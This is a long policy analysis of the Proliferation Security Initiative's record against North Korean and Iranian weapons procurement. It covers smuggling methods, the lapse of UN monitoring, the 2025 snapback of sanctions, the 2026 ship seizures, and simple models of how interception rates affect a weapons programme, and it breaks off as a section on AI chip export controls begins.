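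Most of the cargoes that inspectors found were also outside the PSI's remit. Grenades, fighter aircraft and coal are not weapons of mass destruction or the means to deliver them. The shipments were illegal because of UN sanctions, which bound Thailand, Egypt and Indonesia regardless of their views on the PSI. American officials asking for help could cite a legal duty, which was probably more useful than a voluntary pledge.

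The public record may undercount the PSI's work, though, because governments keep most PSI interdictions secret. Condoleezza Rice credited it with 11 interdictions in the nine months before May 2005, and Robert Joseph said in July 2006 that it had helped stop more than 30 shipments. These totals were not limited to North Korea, and the Congressional Research Service thinks the interdictions might have happened without the PSI. The Service also suggests that PSI contacts may help states coordinate inspections under Resolution 1874. In 2018 PSI members issued a joint statement supporting the latest UN sanctions on North Korea.

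### How North Korea adapted

*A Familiar Story*, published by the North Korea analysis website 38 North (2017), compares enforcement to whack-a-mole because disruptions are usually temporary. When governments closed their ports to Ocean Maritime Management's ships, North Korea began to disguise them. Crews now paint over names, remove flags and broadcast false positions. They may also load a ship so that it looks empty when it is full, or the reverse. False papers can also disguise the cargo. One contract for the Wise Honest required it to stop at a Russian port to get papers for coal it had loaded in North Korea.

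Ship-to-ship transfers move the illegal part of the trade from port to the high seas, where other states have much less power to stop it. A tanker loads fuel legally in another country, meets a North Korean tanker at sea and pumps the fuel across. North Korea can export coal the same way. The UN's *Report of the Panel of Experts established pursuant to resolution 1874 (2009)* (2019) found a "massive increase" in such transfers of coal and petroleum, and concluded that they had made the latest sanctions ineffective.

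For smaller goods, North Korea relies on brokers and front companies. One of them, Glocom, advertised military radios from Malaysia and claimed to have exhibited at three arms fairs there. The UN Panel of Experts traced it to a company in Pyongyang run by North Korea's main intelligence agency. The network bought ordinary electronic parts, mostly in China, and sold finished radios for about $8,000 each. The five electronic cards in one model cost about $15 altogether. An unnamed country exposed the business in July 2016 when it stopped 45 boxes being flown to Eritrea. The Panel's inspectors found padding made from North Korean cigarette packaging inside some rucksacks.

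Imports are harder to catch. Debris from the rockets that North Korea launched in 2012 and 2016 contained the same model of British-made pressure transmitter, but the parts had come through different intermediaries. The Panel traced one batch from the manufacturer's Chinese distributor through two Beijing companies. The second said it had sold the parts in an electronics market and couldn't identify the buyer.

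Glocom's suppliers sent parts to Beijing or to Dandong, a Chinese city on the North Korean border. From there, goods can go to North Korea by road or rail without passing through a third country. The PSI's members can do little about this route except ask the Chinese government to act or stop the goods before they reach China.

### Patrols since 2017

The 2017 resolutions capped North Korea's oil imports and banned many of its exports. Since 2018 warships and patrol aircraft have watched for violations in the seas around the Korean peninsula and China. The United States and Japan provide much of the support, and other contributors include Australia, Britain, Canada, France and New Zealand. No reliable public count of boardings exists, but accounts of the patrols mostly describe tracking ships, photographing them and calling them by radio.

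In 2026, for example, New Zealand sent a frigate, HMNZS Te Mana, and a supply ship, HMNZS Aotearoa, each with a helicopter, on a sanctions patrol in the Yellow Sea and the East China Sea. The patrol was part of a three-month voyage during which the supply ship also refuelled partners' vessels. The Maritime Executive's *New Zealand Conducts UN Patrol Targeting North Korean Sanctions Avoidance* reports that Te Mana covered about 180,000 square nautical miles, monitored seven suspect ships and broadcast 60 warning messages. Its task was to report suspect ships, and the results the navy announced include no boardings.

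Photographs of a transfer can help a government blacklist a ship or persuade its flag state to deregister it, and a crew that is warned knows it has been seen. These are real benefits, even if seven ships may seem few for two naval vessels, but they depend on someone acting on the report later, which became harder after 2024.

### The end of the Panel of Experts

On 28 March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the Panel's mandate. Thirteen of the Security Council's 15 members voted for renewal and China abstained. The Panel closed at the end of April. The sanctions remained in force, because lifting them would require a new resolution, which the United States could veto.

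By then Russia was itself buying North Korean weapons for its war in Ukraine. In October 2024 eleven countries set up a replacement outside the UN, the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (Mr. Sanctions, *Joint Statement on Sanctions Evasion by North Korean Laborers*, 2026). The members are Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Eight of them were also founding members of the PSI.

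The team can publish without Russian or Chinese agreement. But the old Panel included a Russian and a Chinese expert, which made its findings harder to dismiss as a Western view. The new team has no UN mandate and relies on open sources and intelligence from its members. It tells countries in advance what it will say about them, and contacted 35 countries before its 2026 report.

Its first report, in May 2025, covered arms deals with Russia and found that North Korea had supplied up to nine million artillery and rocket rounds in 2024 and at least 100 ballistic missiles. Nine million rounds is about 300 times as many as the Jie Shun was carrying. Russian ships took much of this ammunition directly to Russian ports, so no other government could search it in port.

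The team's second report, in October 2025, covered cyber theft and North Korean IT workers abroad. It found that North Korean hackers had stolen at least $2.8 billion in cryptocurrency between January 2024 and September 2025. Such thefts involve no cargo to interdict, although the money can later pay for goods that must be shipped.

In September 2026 the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team published *The DPRK’s Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions*, which estimated that North Korea had between 35,600 and 101,280 labourers in at least 17 countries. Most were in China, and some were building military drones in Russia. UN members should have sent all such workers home by the end of 2019. The labourers earned the government between $450 million and $800 million in 2025. Even the lower figure is 600 times the payments that American prosecutors traced to the Wise Honest's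 last voyage, though those payments may not have covered the full value of the coal.

Coal exports have recovered too. AsiaOne's *North Korea's sanctioned coal trade rebounds as UN monitoring lapses* (2026) reports that a human rights group in Seoul attributes the recovery to the lack of UN oversight and a shipping network through China and Russia. In October 2026 eleven countries and the European Union promised to keep monitoring North Korea and welcomed new sanctions on its cyber operations and overseas workers. North Korea replied that pressure would not affect its position as a nuclear weapons state, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026).

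### Interdictions and the growth of the arsenal

North Korea tested its first nuclear device in 2006 and its sixth in 2017, the year it also first flight-tested intercontinental missiles. The UN Panel of Experts (2011) estimated that it had 30 to 50 kilograms of plutonium, enough for six to eight weapons. At the start of 2025, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that it had about 50 warheads. All the interdictions described here took place while the arsenal was growing.

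Interdiction did not stop North Korea's weapons programme, even when combined with some of the strictest sanctions the UN has imposed. It is hard to tell whether interdiction slowed the programme, because nobody can observe how fast North Korea would have built weapons without it. Nobody knows how many shipments got through, so the interception rate can't be calculated. A rise in seizures could mean better enforcement or more smuggling.

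The best-known cases are also a poor test, because most of them blocked North Korean exports. They cost the country money it could replace from other sources, but didn't deprive it of parts it needed for warheads or missiles. Stopping imports might have done more, since the UN Panel of Experts found in 2014 that North Korea still depended on foreign suppliers for precision machine tools and some missile components.

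The clearest failure was over uranium enrichment. In 2010 North Korea showed the American scientist Siegfried Hecker a centrifuge plant larger than most experts had thought it could build. A centrifuge has around 100 parts, many difficult to make, and the UN Panel of Experts concluded that numerous illegal purchases had probably gone undetected over the years.

Some evidence suggests that enforcement caused trouble for the buyers. In November 2016 emails quoted by the US Department of Justice, the manager of the Wise Honest asked a partner to negotiate payment in Chinese currency because dollars were "very difficult for us to prepare". He also asked the partner to stall because new UN sanctions were coming. Yet within weeks he was arranging another shipment of more than 26,000 tons of coal.

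## The record against Iran

Iran, the other country the PSI's founders named in 2003, makes purchases for its weapons programmes that look much more like ordinary trade than North Korea's shipments do. By the end of 2017, any shipload of North Korean coal was illegal, whoever the buyer was. But Iran's oil fields, petrochemical plants, car factories and hospitals have good reasons to import valves, gauges, metals and electronics, and its weapons programmes need many of the same goods.

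In a typical purchase, someone working for the programme sets up a trading company, often in a third country. The company orders the goods from a manufacturer or distributor, misstates who will use them, and books space on a normal container ship or cargo flight. The papers may be correct apart from the customer's name.

Warships are not much use against this. The people most likely to notice it are the manufacturer's sales staff, the licensing official who asks about the customer, and the customs officer at a port where the goods change ships. The law also helps them less than it does with North Korea, because Resolution 1929 calls for inspections only of suspect cargo.

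### Gauges, valves and rocket fuel

One of the best-documented cases concerns pressure transducers, gauges that measure the gas pressure in uranium centrifuges. The American company MKS Instruments made them and needed a licence to send them to China. According to American prosecutors, employees of its Shanghai subsidiary obtained licences by naming false customers. A Chinese trader, Sihai Cheng, sent hundreds of the gauges on to Iran between 2009 and 2011. Photographs of Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz show MKS gauges on the centrifuge lines. British police arrested Cheng in 2014, and in 2016 an American court sentenced him to nine years in prison.

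The smugglers in this case applied for export licenses, and American officials approved them. After that, China's government was the last one able to stop the gauges.

In 2013 a court in Hamburg convicted four men of helping to supply valves for a heavy-water reactor that Iran was building at Arak. Such a reactor can run on natural uranium, and its spent fuel contains plutonium that a state could use in bombs. Some of the valves came from Germany and others from India, and the buyers used companies in Turkey and Azerbaijan to hide the destination. As with the gauges, the convictions came too late to stop deliveries.

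More recent cases involve missile fuel and drones. The U.S. Treasury reports that an Iranian, Mostafa Rostami Sani, procured dozens of tonnes of sodium perchlorate for Parchin Chemical Industries, which imports and exports chemicals for Iran's defence industry and had been on the American sanctions list since 2008. Manufacturers can turn sodium perchlorate into the oxidiser for solid rocket fuel. The Treasury sanctioned Rostami Sani and his company in December 2025. It later sanctioned a company in Turkey, which has endorsed the initiative, for supporting Rostami Sani's company.

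Another company, Pishgam Electronic Safeh, bought thousands of servomotors, small motors that can move a drone's control surfaces. The Treasury also says such motors have turned up in the wreckage of Shahed-136 attack drones. Its sanctions may prevent another order by cutting a supplier off from banks and customers, but they can't recover motors already bought.

### What officials say the PSI stopped

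In 2006 Robert Joseph, the American under secretary of state, said that PSI cooperation had stopped the export of controlled equipment and dual-use goods to Iran's missile programme. He added that one partner had stopped equipment related to heavy water from reaching the nuclear programme. These claims are plausible because they describe a government stopping an export on its own territory, which the PSI should be best at. The steel plates and rocket-fuel ingredient that American officials described in 2008 were similar cases.

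But Joseph did not identify the suppliers or the countries involved, so outsiders cannot tell how much the PSI contributed. A licensing office might have refused to approve the heavy-water equipment even without the PSI. The PSI deserves real credit if its part was a call from Washington that arrived before the goods left, but governments leave out that kind of detail.

For a few years there was a better source. Resolution 1929 created a panel of experts on Iran in 2010, separate from the one on North Korea, and it examined seizures until the nuclear deal ended its work. Its best-known cases involved weapons leaving Iran:

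- In October 2010 Nigeria found rockets and other weapons at a Lagos port in 13 containers whose papers listed building materials.
- In March 2011 the Israeli navy boarded the Victoria, a Liberian-flagged ship in the Mediterranean, and found anti-ship missiles.
- In March 2014 it boarded the Klos C, a Panamanian-flagged ship in the Red Sea, and found rockets in a cargo that included bags of cement.

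Nigeria had not yet endorsed the initiative, and Israel acted alone at sea. As in most of the famous North Korean cases, the seized goods were exports, so the seizures did not deprive Iran's own programmes of parts. The panel also looked at seizures of dual-use goods such as carbon fibre, which can be used in centrifuge rotors. These seizures received far less attention but probably mattered more to the nuclear programme.

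### A changing legal basis

Whether a customs officer could cite a UN rule against a shipment to Iran has depended a good deal on the year.

| Period | UN rules on goods for Iran |
|---|---|
| 2006 to January 2016 | Growing bans on nuclear goods, missile goods and major weapons |
| January 2016 to October 2020 | Nuclear-related goods, missile goods and major weapons allowed only with prior approval |
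| October 2020 to October 2023 | Limits on major conventional weapons gone |
| October 2023 to September 2025 | Limits on missile goods gone too |
| Since 27 September 2025 | Earlier bans back in force, according to Western governments; no bans, according to Iran, China and Russia |

The 2016 changes came from the nuclear deal Iran had made the year before with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear work in return for relief from sanctions. Resolution 2231, which endorsed the deal, set up a procurement channel for governments seeking approval to sell Iran nuclear-related goods. The channel gave honest importers a legal route and made purchases outside it more suspicious.

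The missile limits were supposed to last eight years. Davenport thinks they probably slowed Iran's exports of missiles and drones, but they did not stop the exports. The UN Secretariat examined debris from missiles fired by the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen. The debris was consistent with Iranian designs and contained parts made after Resolution 2231 took effect.

When the UN limits lapsed on 18 October 2023, the law on missile goods returned to roughly what it had been at the time of the So San. Russia, for instance, could buy Iranian missiles without violating UN restrictions. The United States, the European Union and Britain kept their own sanctions, so their customs officers still had rules to enforce, but officers at transshipment ports elsewhere might have had none.

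### How snapback worked

Resolution 2231 contained an unusual procedure for bringing the old sanctions back. A participant in the deal could notify the Security Council that another participant was seriously failing to meet its commitments. The Council then had 30 days to adopt a resolution keeping the sanctions lifted. If it did not, the sanctions returned automatically.

Russia or China can normally veto new sanctions. The drafters designed this procedure so that the old sanctions would return unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted, which any permanent member could veto. The United States could not start the procedure because it had left the deal, but the three European participants could.

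Britain, France and Germany did so on 28 August 2025, citing Iran's "persistent and significant non-performance", according to the German Federal Foreign Office's *E3 joint statement on Iran* (2025). They offered to postpone the deadline if Iran resumed talks with the United States, met its obligations to international inspectors and dealt with its stock of highly enriched uranium. They later complained that Iran had not engaged seriously. On 19 September only Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted to keep the sanctions lifted, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*. The resolution needed nine votes, so it failed without a veto.

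Six UN resolutions against Iran took effect again on 27 September. According to the Jerusalem Post, Resolution 1737 bans the supply of nuclear-related technology and freezes the assets of people and companies in the enrichment programme, Resolution 1747 bans arms transfers to and from Iran, and Resolution 1929, the last of the six, also covers ballistic missiles. Iran Watch's *Supporting Snapback of UN Sanctions on Iran with Additional Sanctions* (2025) reports that four days later the United States sanctioned 44 people and entities for their part in Iran's nuclear programme and weapons procurement.

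Iran called the whole procedure illegal. Its Foreign Ministry said in the *Statement by the Foreign Ministry of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) that Resolution 2231 and its limits would end on schedule on 18 October 2025. The Security Council was still arguing about this in June 2026, when it met to discuss whether the committee that supervises the sanctions had any standing (Arab News, *Arab, Western powers sound alarm over Iran nuclear stockpile*). In September China and Russia vetoed the mandate of the expert panel meant to monitor the sanctions, arguing that the UN measures no longer existed (Ukrinform, 2026).

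The restored UN rules are strongest in countries that were already cooperating. They give a Japanese or German customs service an international duty to cite, but those services already had national sanctions to enforce. A willing government with weak laws gains more, because it now has a UN obligation to write into its laws. China, where many of the goods come from, does not recognise that obligation.

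The Prague meeting of January 2026 was aimed at the willing governments. According to Iran Watch, officials discussed how to use "all relevant national measures and capabilities" to carry out the resolutions, and the United States offered aid specific to particular countries and sectors. Such aid matters because a government that doesn't know how to draft an offence or check a customer can do little against a front company.

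### What PSI members promised

On the day the missile limits lapsed in 2023, 47 PSI states issued a joint statement to fill part of the gap. The official text, published by the German Federal Foreign Office, applies the four commitments of the 2003 Statement of Interdiction Principles specifically to missile-related materials going to or from Iran. Its most obvious addition is drones. The signers also promised to have domestic processes in place to carry out these commitments and urged all countries to ensure their laws were adequate, but they committed no money and set no deadlines.

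The statement could not make a sale illegal in a country that had no law against it. But with it, the governments told Iran and its suppliers that they would keep treating missile goods as suspect, and officials could cite it as a recent promise when asking one another for help. Washington did not seem to expect to rely mainly on interdiction. Its announcement that day, which Iran Watch carries as *The United States’ Commitment to Countering Iranian Weapons Development and Proliferation* (2023), listed sanctions, export controls, diplomacy and cooperation with private industry before interdictions. Washington also issued new guidance to companies on how Iran buys missile parts.

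The statement of 2 October 2026, which 56 states signed, is much broader. According to Veto, the signers promised to prevent goods that could contribute to weapons of mass destruction or their delivery systems from being transferred to or from Iran, directly or indirectly, from or through their territory. They included drones again and added the conventional arms that the restored resolutions restrict. Their promises on information, national laws and support for interdictions were much the same as in 2023.

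The main difference is the basis for the promise. In 2023 the signers had only their own laws and the PSI's principles, whereas in 2026 they promised to carry out Security Council resolutions that they regard as binding. They would have the same duties without signing. The words "or through it" are perhaps the most useful part, because they cover goods in transit, which many countries' laws handle badly.

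The signers also went beyond shipments by expressing support for Operation Economic Outcast, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US, partners tighten efforts to block weapons transfers to Iran*. The U.S. Treasury dates this American campaign from August 2026. It targets the networks that Iran uses to smuggle oil, evade sanctions and fund terrorism. Cutting off revenue may hurt weapons programmes too, but much less directly than seizing a shipment of gyroscopes. The signers' support will not have reassured governments that already regard the PSI as a tool of American policy.

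### The boarding off Sri Lanka

In November 2025, two months after snapback, American special operations forces boarded a cargo ship sailing from China to Iran. The ship was in the Indian Ocean, several hundred miles from Sri Lanka. They took part of the cargo and let the ship continue. *U.S. Forces Raid Ship, Seize Cargo Headed to Iran from China* (Faucon and Seligman, 2025) quoted officials as saying that the seized cargo was for companies that buy for Iran's missile programme, and that the Americans destroyed it. Samaa TV reported that American forces had not intercepted cargo on this route for several years.

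The goods reportedly included spectrometers, which analyse the composition of materials, and gyroscopes, which help keep a missile on course. But an official said it remained unclear exactly what the ship was carrying, according to Kurdistan24's *U.S. Forces Board Vessel in Indian Ocean, Seize Cargo Bound for Iran*. The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Intercepts Ship Carrying Chinese Missile Components to Iran* (2025) identified the ship as probably the Honestar, which has sailed under many names.

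If the reports are right, this was a rare PSI-style operation that fit the popular image, with commandos, a ship on the open ocean and a small amount of dual-use cargo. It depended on intelligence precise enough to identify part of one ship's cargo. But officials described it as an American operation and credited no partner. If the ship had a valid flag, the boarding needed the flag state's consent, even after snapback. Returning the goods to the exporting country, as is usual, made little sense because that country was China.

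### Seizures during the blockade

The war with Iran that began at the end of February 2026 changed what the United States was willing to do at sea. The US began blockading Iranian ports in mid-April and seized its first ship, the Iranian-flagged cargo ship Touska, on 19 April.

The crew ignored warnings for six hours, according to American commanders. President Donald Trump said the navy stopped the ship by "blowing a hole in the engineroom" and that marines had taken custody of it (Fortune, 2026). The Touska was part of the fleet of Iran's state shipping line and was near the Iranian port of Chabahar, according to This Is Beirut. Shipping data that Fox News examined show that the ship had recently made several stops at Zhuhai, in southern China.

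The ship's cargo is less certain. *Seized Iranian ship likely carrying equipment deemed dual-use by US, sources say* (Saul, 2026) cites security sources who said the ship was probably carrying dual-use goods. Marine Link reported that one of them said it had carried such goods before, but the sources gave no details. Trump called the cargo "a gift from China". Iran's foreign ministry said the Touska was a purely civilian ship and the seizure was unlawful, and its military accused the Americans of "armed piracy".

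Both descriptions of the cargo could be accurate. The American command's list of goods it might capture included metals, pipes and electronic components, which many civilian ships carry. In peacetime, officials would have needed to show that particular pipes were for a particular programme. Under the blockade, they could stop the Touska because of its destination, without showing what the cargo was for.

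It also let them act without asking the flag state's permission. Panama had a boarding agreement with the United States, but when the Panamanian-flagged Vela Nova headed for an Iranian port on 11 August, an American helicopter fired two missiles into its engine room, according to Xinhua's *U.S. forces disable ship accused of breaching Iran blockade* (2026). The missiles started a fire, which the maritime security firm Vanguard said was later put out. No PSI procedure for dealing with an uncooperative captain resembles this attack.

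Xinhua's *U.S. says it stops 3 commercial vessels attempting to breach Iran blockade* (2026) reported that American forces resumed the blockade on 14 July, after Trump declared an April ceasefire over. By 11 August they counted 55 ships redirected, three disabled and two boarded, so most captains turned round when told to. That kept their cargoes out of Iran for the moment, but the shippers still had the goods and could try another route. The figures cover ships of every kind, so they do not show how many weapons parts the blockade stopped.

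America's closest PSI partners kept some distance from the fighting. France, Germany and Britain had started snapback, but their leaders said on 28 February that they had not taken part in the strikes on Iran (Iran Watch, 2026). In May, while the United States was stopping ships bound for Iran, a group of countries announced political support for a multinational mission to protect trade in the Strait of Hormuz. They described the mission as "distinct from any other military campaign" and said that it would start only in a permissive environment (UK government, 2026).

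### What still got through

Over two decades, governments working together have contributed laws, information, port seizures and promises. Their clearest joint achievement in 2025 and 2026 was legal and diplomatic, when three European governments restored the UN sanctions and 56 PSI states promised to enforce them. The United States carried out the boarding off Sri Lanka and the seizure of the Touska. Other PSI members may have made quiet port seizures in the same period, which would fit how they usually work, but they have not publicised any comparable success.

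Goods kept reaching Iran. The gauges at Natanz arrived while UN sanctions were in force, and the servomotors reached factories that built them into drones. The purchase of sodium perchlorate involved dozens of tonnes. In 2026 the U.S. Treasury was still finding new targets, including a scheme to buy ballistic missile technology and nuclear research equipment.

This evidence is biased because most of it comes from successful purchases that investigators later traced. When a supplier refuses a strange order or a buyer gives up, there is no wreckage to examine. Sanctions lists also mix completed deliveries with attempts. They are good evidence that Iran could still find sellers, but they don't show how many sellers refused first or how much more Iran had to pay those who agreed.

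## How much interdiction slows a weapons programme

The cases against North Korea and Iran don't show the share of the trade that interdiction stopped, or how much it delayed either country's weapons programme. American officials have mostly answered such questions by counting successful interdictions.

### The official counts

Four figures have appeared in public:

- In May 2005, Rice (2005), in *Remarks on the Second Anniversary of the Proliferation Security Initiative*, reported 11 "successful efforts" with ten partners in the previous nine months.
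- In June 2006, Robert Joseph counted "roughly two dozen" occasions between April 2005 and April 2006, according to the Congressional Research Service.
- In July 2006, Joseph (2006), in *The Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism*, put the total at more than 30 shipments, including the centrifuge parts for Libya.
- By 2009 the figure was at least fifty, according to CSIS's *Counterproliferation Strategy & the Proliferation Security Initiative*, an article from a Washington think tank.

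If these figures all count the same kind of thing, the pace was about 15 a year in 2004–05, 24 in 2005–06 and perhaps seven a year after that. Such a fall could mean that smugglers had given up or found better routes, or that PSI members were trying less hard.

Officials' counts of successful interdictions may well cover different things, since they referred variously to efforts, occasions and shipments. The Arms Control Association's *Interdiction Initiative Successes Assessed* notes that in two of the five cases officials described in 2008, the goods never left the supplier's territory. One of those two was a refused export licence, which is ordinary work for a licensing office.

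The counts are also incomplete. An American official told Arms Control Today that interdictions were "highly classified" and that other countries might be carrying them out without Washington's knowledge.

Even a complete count of interdictions would not show what share of attempts officials stopped unless the total number of attempts was also known. Twenty stops in a year could be half of 40 attempts or 5% of 400. The opening statement at a hearing of the U.S. House of Representatives (2005) gave the PSI only a partial grade because "we obviously have no idea what proliferation PSI is missing". It also treated Rice's 11 successes as a sign of worrying levels of trafficking.

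In *The Proliferation Security Initiative: A Glass Half-Full* (2007), Mark Valencia, a maritime policy analyst and PSI sceptic, compared 30 interdictions in three years with a Stanford database that recorded an average of 65.5 nuclear trafficking incidents a year. He suggested that this was a rather poor result. The interdictions equal about 15% of three years of incidents at that average, but this isn't an interception rate, because the interdictions included missile goods, the database covered only nuclear trafficking, and no database can include shipments that nobody noticed.

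Governments would also have stopped some of these shipments without the PSI. In four of the five cases from 2008, the shipments broke national or UN rules, so the Arms Control Association says it is impossible to know whether states would have acted together without the PSI. *Interdiction* (Valencia, 2011) records that India, a non-member, stopped a North Korean plane from delivering cargo to Iran in August 2008 because Washington asked it to. CSIS found a State Department presentation that listed the Chong Chon Gang among PSI cases, although the connection was tenuous. CSIS concludes that the PSI is useful mainly as a forum where experts can compare methods.

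Even a real rise in interdictions would not necessarily show that the PSI was working. The Congressional Research Service points out that it could come from more trafficking or better intelligence. For instance, a new informer in a smuggling network would raise the count even if the PSI played no part.

### What the auditors asked for

The GAO asked for improvements three times. In a classified report in September 2006, it recommended that the Defense and State departments set clear policies for their PSI work, choose indicators to measure its results, and develop a strategy with other members for resolving problems with interdictions. The departments disagreed. Congress supported the recommendations in a 2007 law, but only as a non-binding "sense of Congress".

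In 2008 GAO found that no agency had adopted such indicators and that the departments still had no written strategy. The administration said it didn't need a new directive on the PSI because an eight-page one from 2002 already covered interdiction, but that directive predated the PSI. GAO extended its request for indicators to the customs service, the FBI and the Coast Guard.

By March 2012 the agencies had written policies but still had no useful indicators. GAO reported that they had led or joined 22 PSI activities in three years without a way to tell what these had achieved. The FBI's indicator was whether it took part in at least one exercise a year. The State Department's indicator was "An Effective Global Network Countering WMD Proliferation-Related Trafficking", and the department changed the measures behind it from year to year. It missed its 2009 target of 100 endorsing states and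 set no target for the next two years.

Officials had some good reasons for not wanting to measure the PSI's success by the number of interdictions. They told GAO that a rise could reflect a failure to deter smuggling. They also said that the PSI builds capacity but does not include interdictions, and that they could not credit it with successful ones. This is hard to reconcile with what Rice and Joseph had said a few years earlier.

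GAO suggested tracing the steps from spending to results. An agency could record what it spent on a course about gaps in the law, how many officials attended, what they learned and whether their governments later changed the law. This would not show how many shipments the new law stopped, but it would be much better than counting exercises. The Defense Department partly agreed with the recommendation, but the State Department rejected it, partly because it did not want to "grade" the members of a voluntary group.

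GAO has since closed its 2008 and 2012 recommendations as implemented, although they appear to have been only partly carried out. According to GAO's own notes, Congress ended the annual PSI report in 2015, and the State Department chose the 2011 tool-sharing programme as its framework without adding performance measures. The department still believes that such measures do not suit the PSI.

The PSI may not have to achieve much to be worth its direct cost. The Defense Department reported spending about $519,000 on it in one year, not counting salaries or fuel for ships.

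### What an interception rate does

Nobody knows the real interception rate, so the best available approach is to calculate the effect of different rates. At an interception rate of *p*, a buyer who sends *S* shipments receives *S*(1 − *p*) of them on average, so a buyer who needs *N* deliveries must send *N*/(1 − *p*) shipments.

That assumes the buyer can carry on after a seizure. Suppose instead that one seizure exposes the whole network, because the shipping documents lead investigators to the seller, the front company and the bank. On average, the network sends 1/*p* shipments, including the one that officials catch, so it delivers 1/*p* − 1, or (1 − *p*)/*p*.

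| Interception rate | Shipments sent for each delivery | Average deliveries before the first seizure |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 | 19 |
| 20% | 1.25 | 4 |
| 50% | 2 | 1 |
| 80% | 5 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 10 | 0.11 |

The buyer's bill rises slowly at first as the interception rate increases, then very steeply. Intercepting 20% of shipments adds only 25% to the bill, while going from 80% to 90% doubles it. A government that badly wants a weapon will probably pay 25% more, so at low interception rates the lost goods alone make little difference.

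Seizing the same share of shipments can delay a programme much longer if investigators also expose the network behind them. A programme that needs 20 deliveries, one after another, will on average send 25 shipments and lose five if officials catch 20% of them. If it can replace each lost cargo in a month, the seizures delay it by five months. If each seizure also leads investigators to break up the network, and a new one takes six months to build, the delay is two and a half years.

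At a rate of 20%, the number of deliveries would also vary widely by chance around the average of four. One network in five would lose its first shipment, while about one in nine would deliver ten or more. The three shipments that A. Q. Khan's network delivered before the BBC China seizure would fit a rate of 25%, but one network can't establish a rate.

### Where the arithmetic fails

Both formulas assume that every shipment has the same chance of getting through, whatever happened to the others, but real shipments often share a route, a front company or an informer. Suppose a buyer uses five equally busy networks, and officials have thoroughly infiltrated one but know nothing about the other four. They catch every shipment from the infiltrated network, which is 20% of the total, and none from the others. The buyer soon learns which networks to use.

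The interception rate also changes as smugglers learn. National Institute Press acknowledges that some proliferators have changed their practices to avoid interdiction, sometimes after "an adjustment period". A measure that catches half of all shipments in its first year might catch a far smaller share a few years later.

Large cargoes are easier to find than small ones. Cirincione and Williams (2005), of the Carnegie Endowment, called the PSI "a good program that has been puffed up out of proportion" and thought it particularly useful against large, observable shipments, such as a boatload of centrifuges. A buyer can split a cargo into small parcels to make it harder to find, but this doesn't work for a rocket motor or a large machine tool.

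Assuming that the buyer can replace lost goods can understate the effect of interdiction. A buyer who loses an ordinary valve can order another. But if only one company makes a part, a second order may alert that company, and the buyer may have no other source. One seizure could then delay everything that depends on the part, even if all the other shipments arrive.

The buyer could also learn to make the part at home, which limits how much interdiction can raise the cost. Suppose home production costs five times as much as smuggling the part in without losses. Once officials catch more than 80% of shipments, making the part is cheaper than smuggling it, and catching even more doesn't raise the buyer's cost further. Learning to make it may still take years, though, and that delay may be the main benefit for a government that wants to slow a programme.

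### Fewer goods, higher costs and deterrence

Interdiction can reduce the number of goods a programme receives, raise their price and delay their arrival, or deter suppliers and carriers from taking part. The evidence is much stronger for some of these effects than for others.

Governments seized goods and sometimes displayed them, so it is easy to show that buyers lost them. It is much harder to show that a programme ended up with less than it needed. Even Libya's case doesn't settle this, because Libya gave up its nuclear programme within months of losing the centrifuge parts, and nobody found out how well it could have replaced them. Some stops took nothing from the buyer. Valencia mentions a North Korean ship that Hong Kong detained in 2006 and found empty, and another on which Indian officials found nothing illegal in 2009.

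Supporters and sceptics mostly agree that interdiction adds cost and delay. Rice said that PSI cooperation had made the trade "increasingly difficult and costly". John Wolf, the former official who denied that the BBC China was a PSI operation, still told Boese that the initiative "raises the price of" proliferation. In 2007 Valencia wrote that the focus on interdiction had "no doubt" constrained some of the trade, or at least forced smugglers to change tactics. In the later update, Valencia changed "no doubt" to "probably".

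Changes in smugglers' tactics are some evidence that smuggling has become more expensive or slower. Smugglers would not repaint ships or buy parts through a chain of companies if the direct route were safe. But they do these things to get around export controls, sanctions and banks as well as interdiction, and the PSI is only a small part of the effort to stop them. None of these assessments estimates the added expense or the delay in months. Invoices and emails from court cases could provide some figures, but only for the networks that investigators found.

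Deterrence might be the largest effect, but it is the hardest to detect because a deterred supplier sends nothing to seize. A National Institute Press study maintains that the PSI has deterred proliferators "in specific cases and even in general", but acknowledges that this is harder to measure and prove than its success in stopping shipments. The study relies partly on anonymous interviews and was written by founders of the initiative, who knew more than most outsiders but had a reputation to defend. On the day of Rice's speech, the Arms Control Association's *The Proliferation Security Initiative in Perspective* (2005) called the PSI's actual impact on the spread of weapons "unsubstantiated".

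Denmark's ambassador to Washington, Ulrik Federspiel, told the same anniversary event that missile shipments had "fallen significantly in the lifetime of PSI", but Boese's account of the event includes no figures to support this. Even if shipments did fall, PSI may not have been the cause, since Libya, one of North Korea's missile customers, had given up its longer-range missiles during those two years.

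Even when a ship turns back, as the Kang Nam 1 did in 2009, the reason may be disputed. Valencia mentions a blocked payment at a Malaysian bank and the possibility that the voyage was a North Korean trap to embarrass the United States.

Even a low interception rate, however, should deter some carriers. Suppose a carrier earns a fee for each delivery but loses *L* if officials catch the shipment, which happens with probability *p*. To break even, it needs a fee of at least *Lp*/(1 − *p*). If officials catch one shipment in a hundred, a shipping line that would lose a business worth $100 million needs about $1 million per delivery, which few buyers of valves would pay. A front company with $10,000 to lose needs only about $100.

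Interdiction can drive established firms out of the trade if they know what they are carrying and expect to suffer for it. It does much less to deter newly registered companies that their owners can quickly abandon, which may be one reason Iran's buyers use so many of them.

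## How AI chips and chipmaking equipment are controlled and smuggled

People who buy AI chips illegally for China use front companies, much as Iran's buyers do. But no treaty or UN resolution restricts AI chips, so a shipment is usually illegal only because it breaks American export controls or the rules of a government that has chosen to match them. These controls target countries, above all China, rather than particular AI projects.

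### Which chips need an American licence

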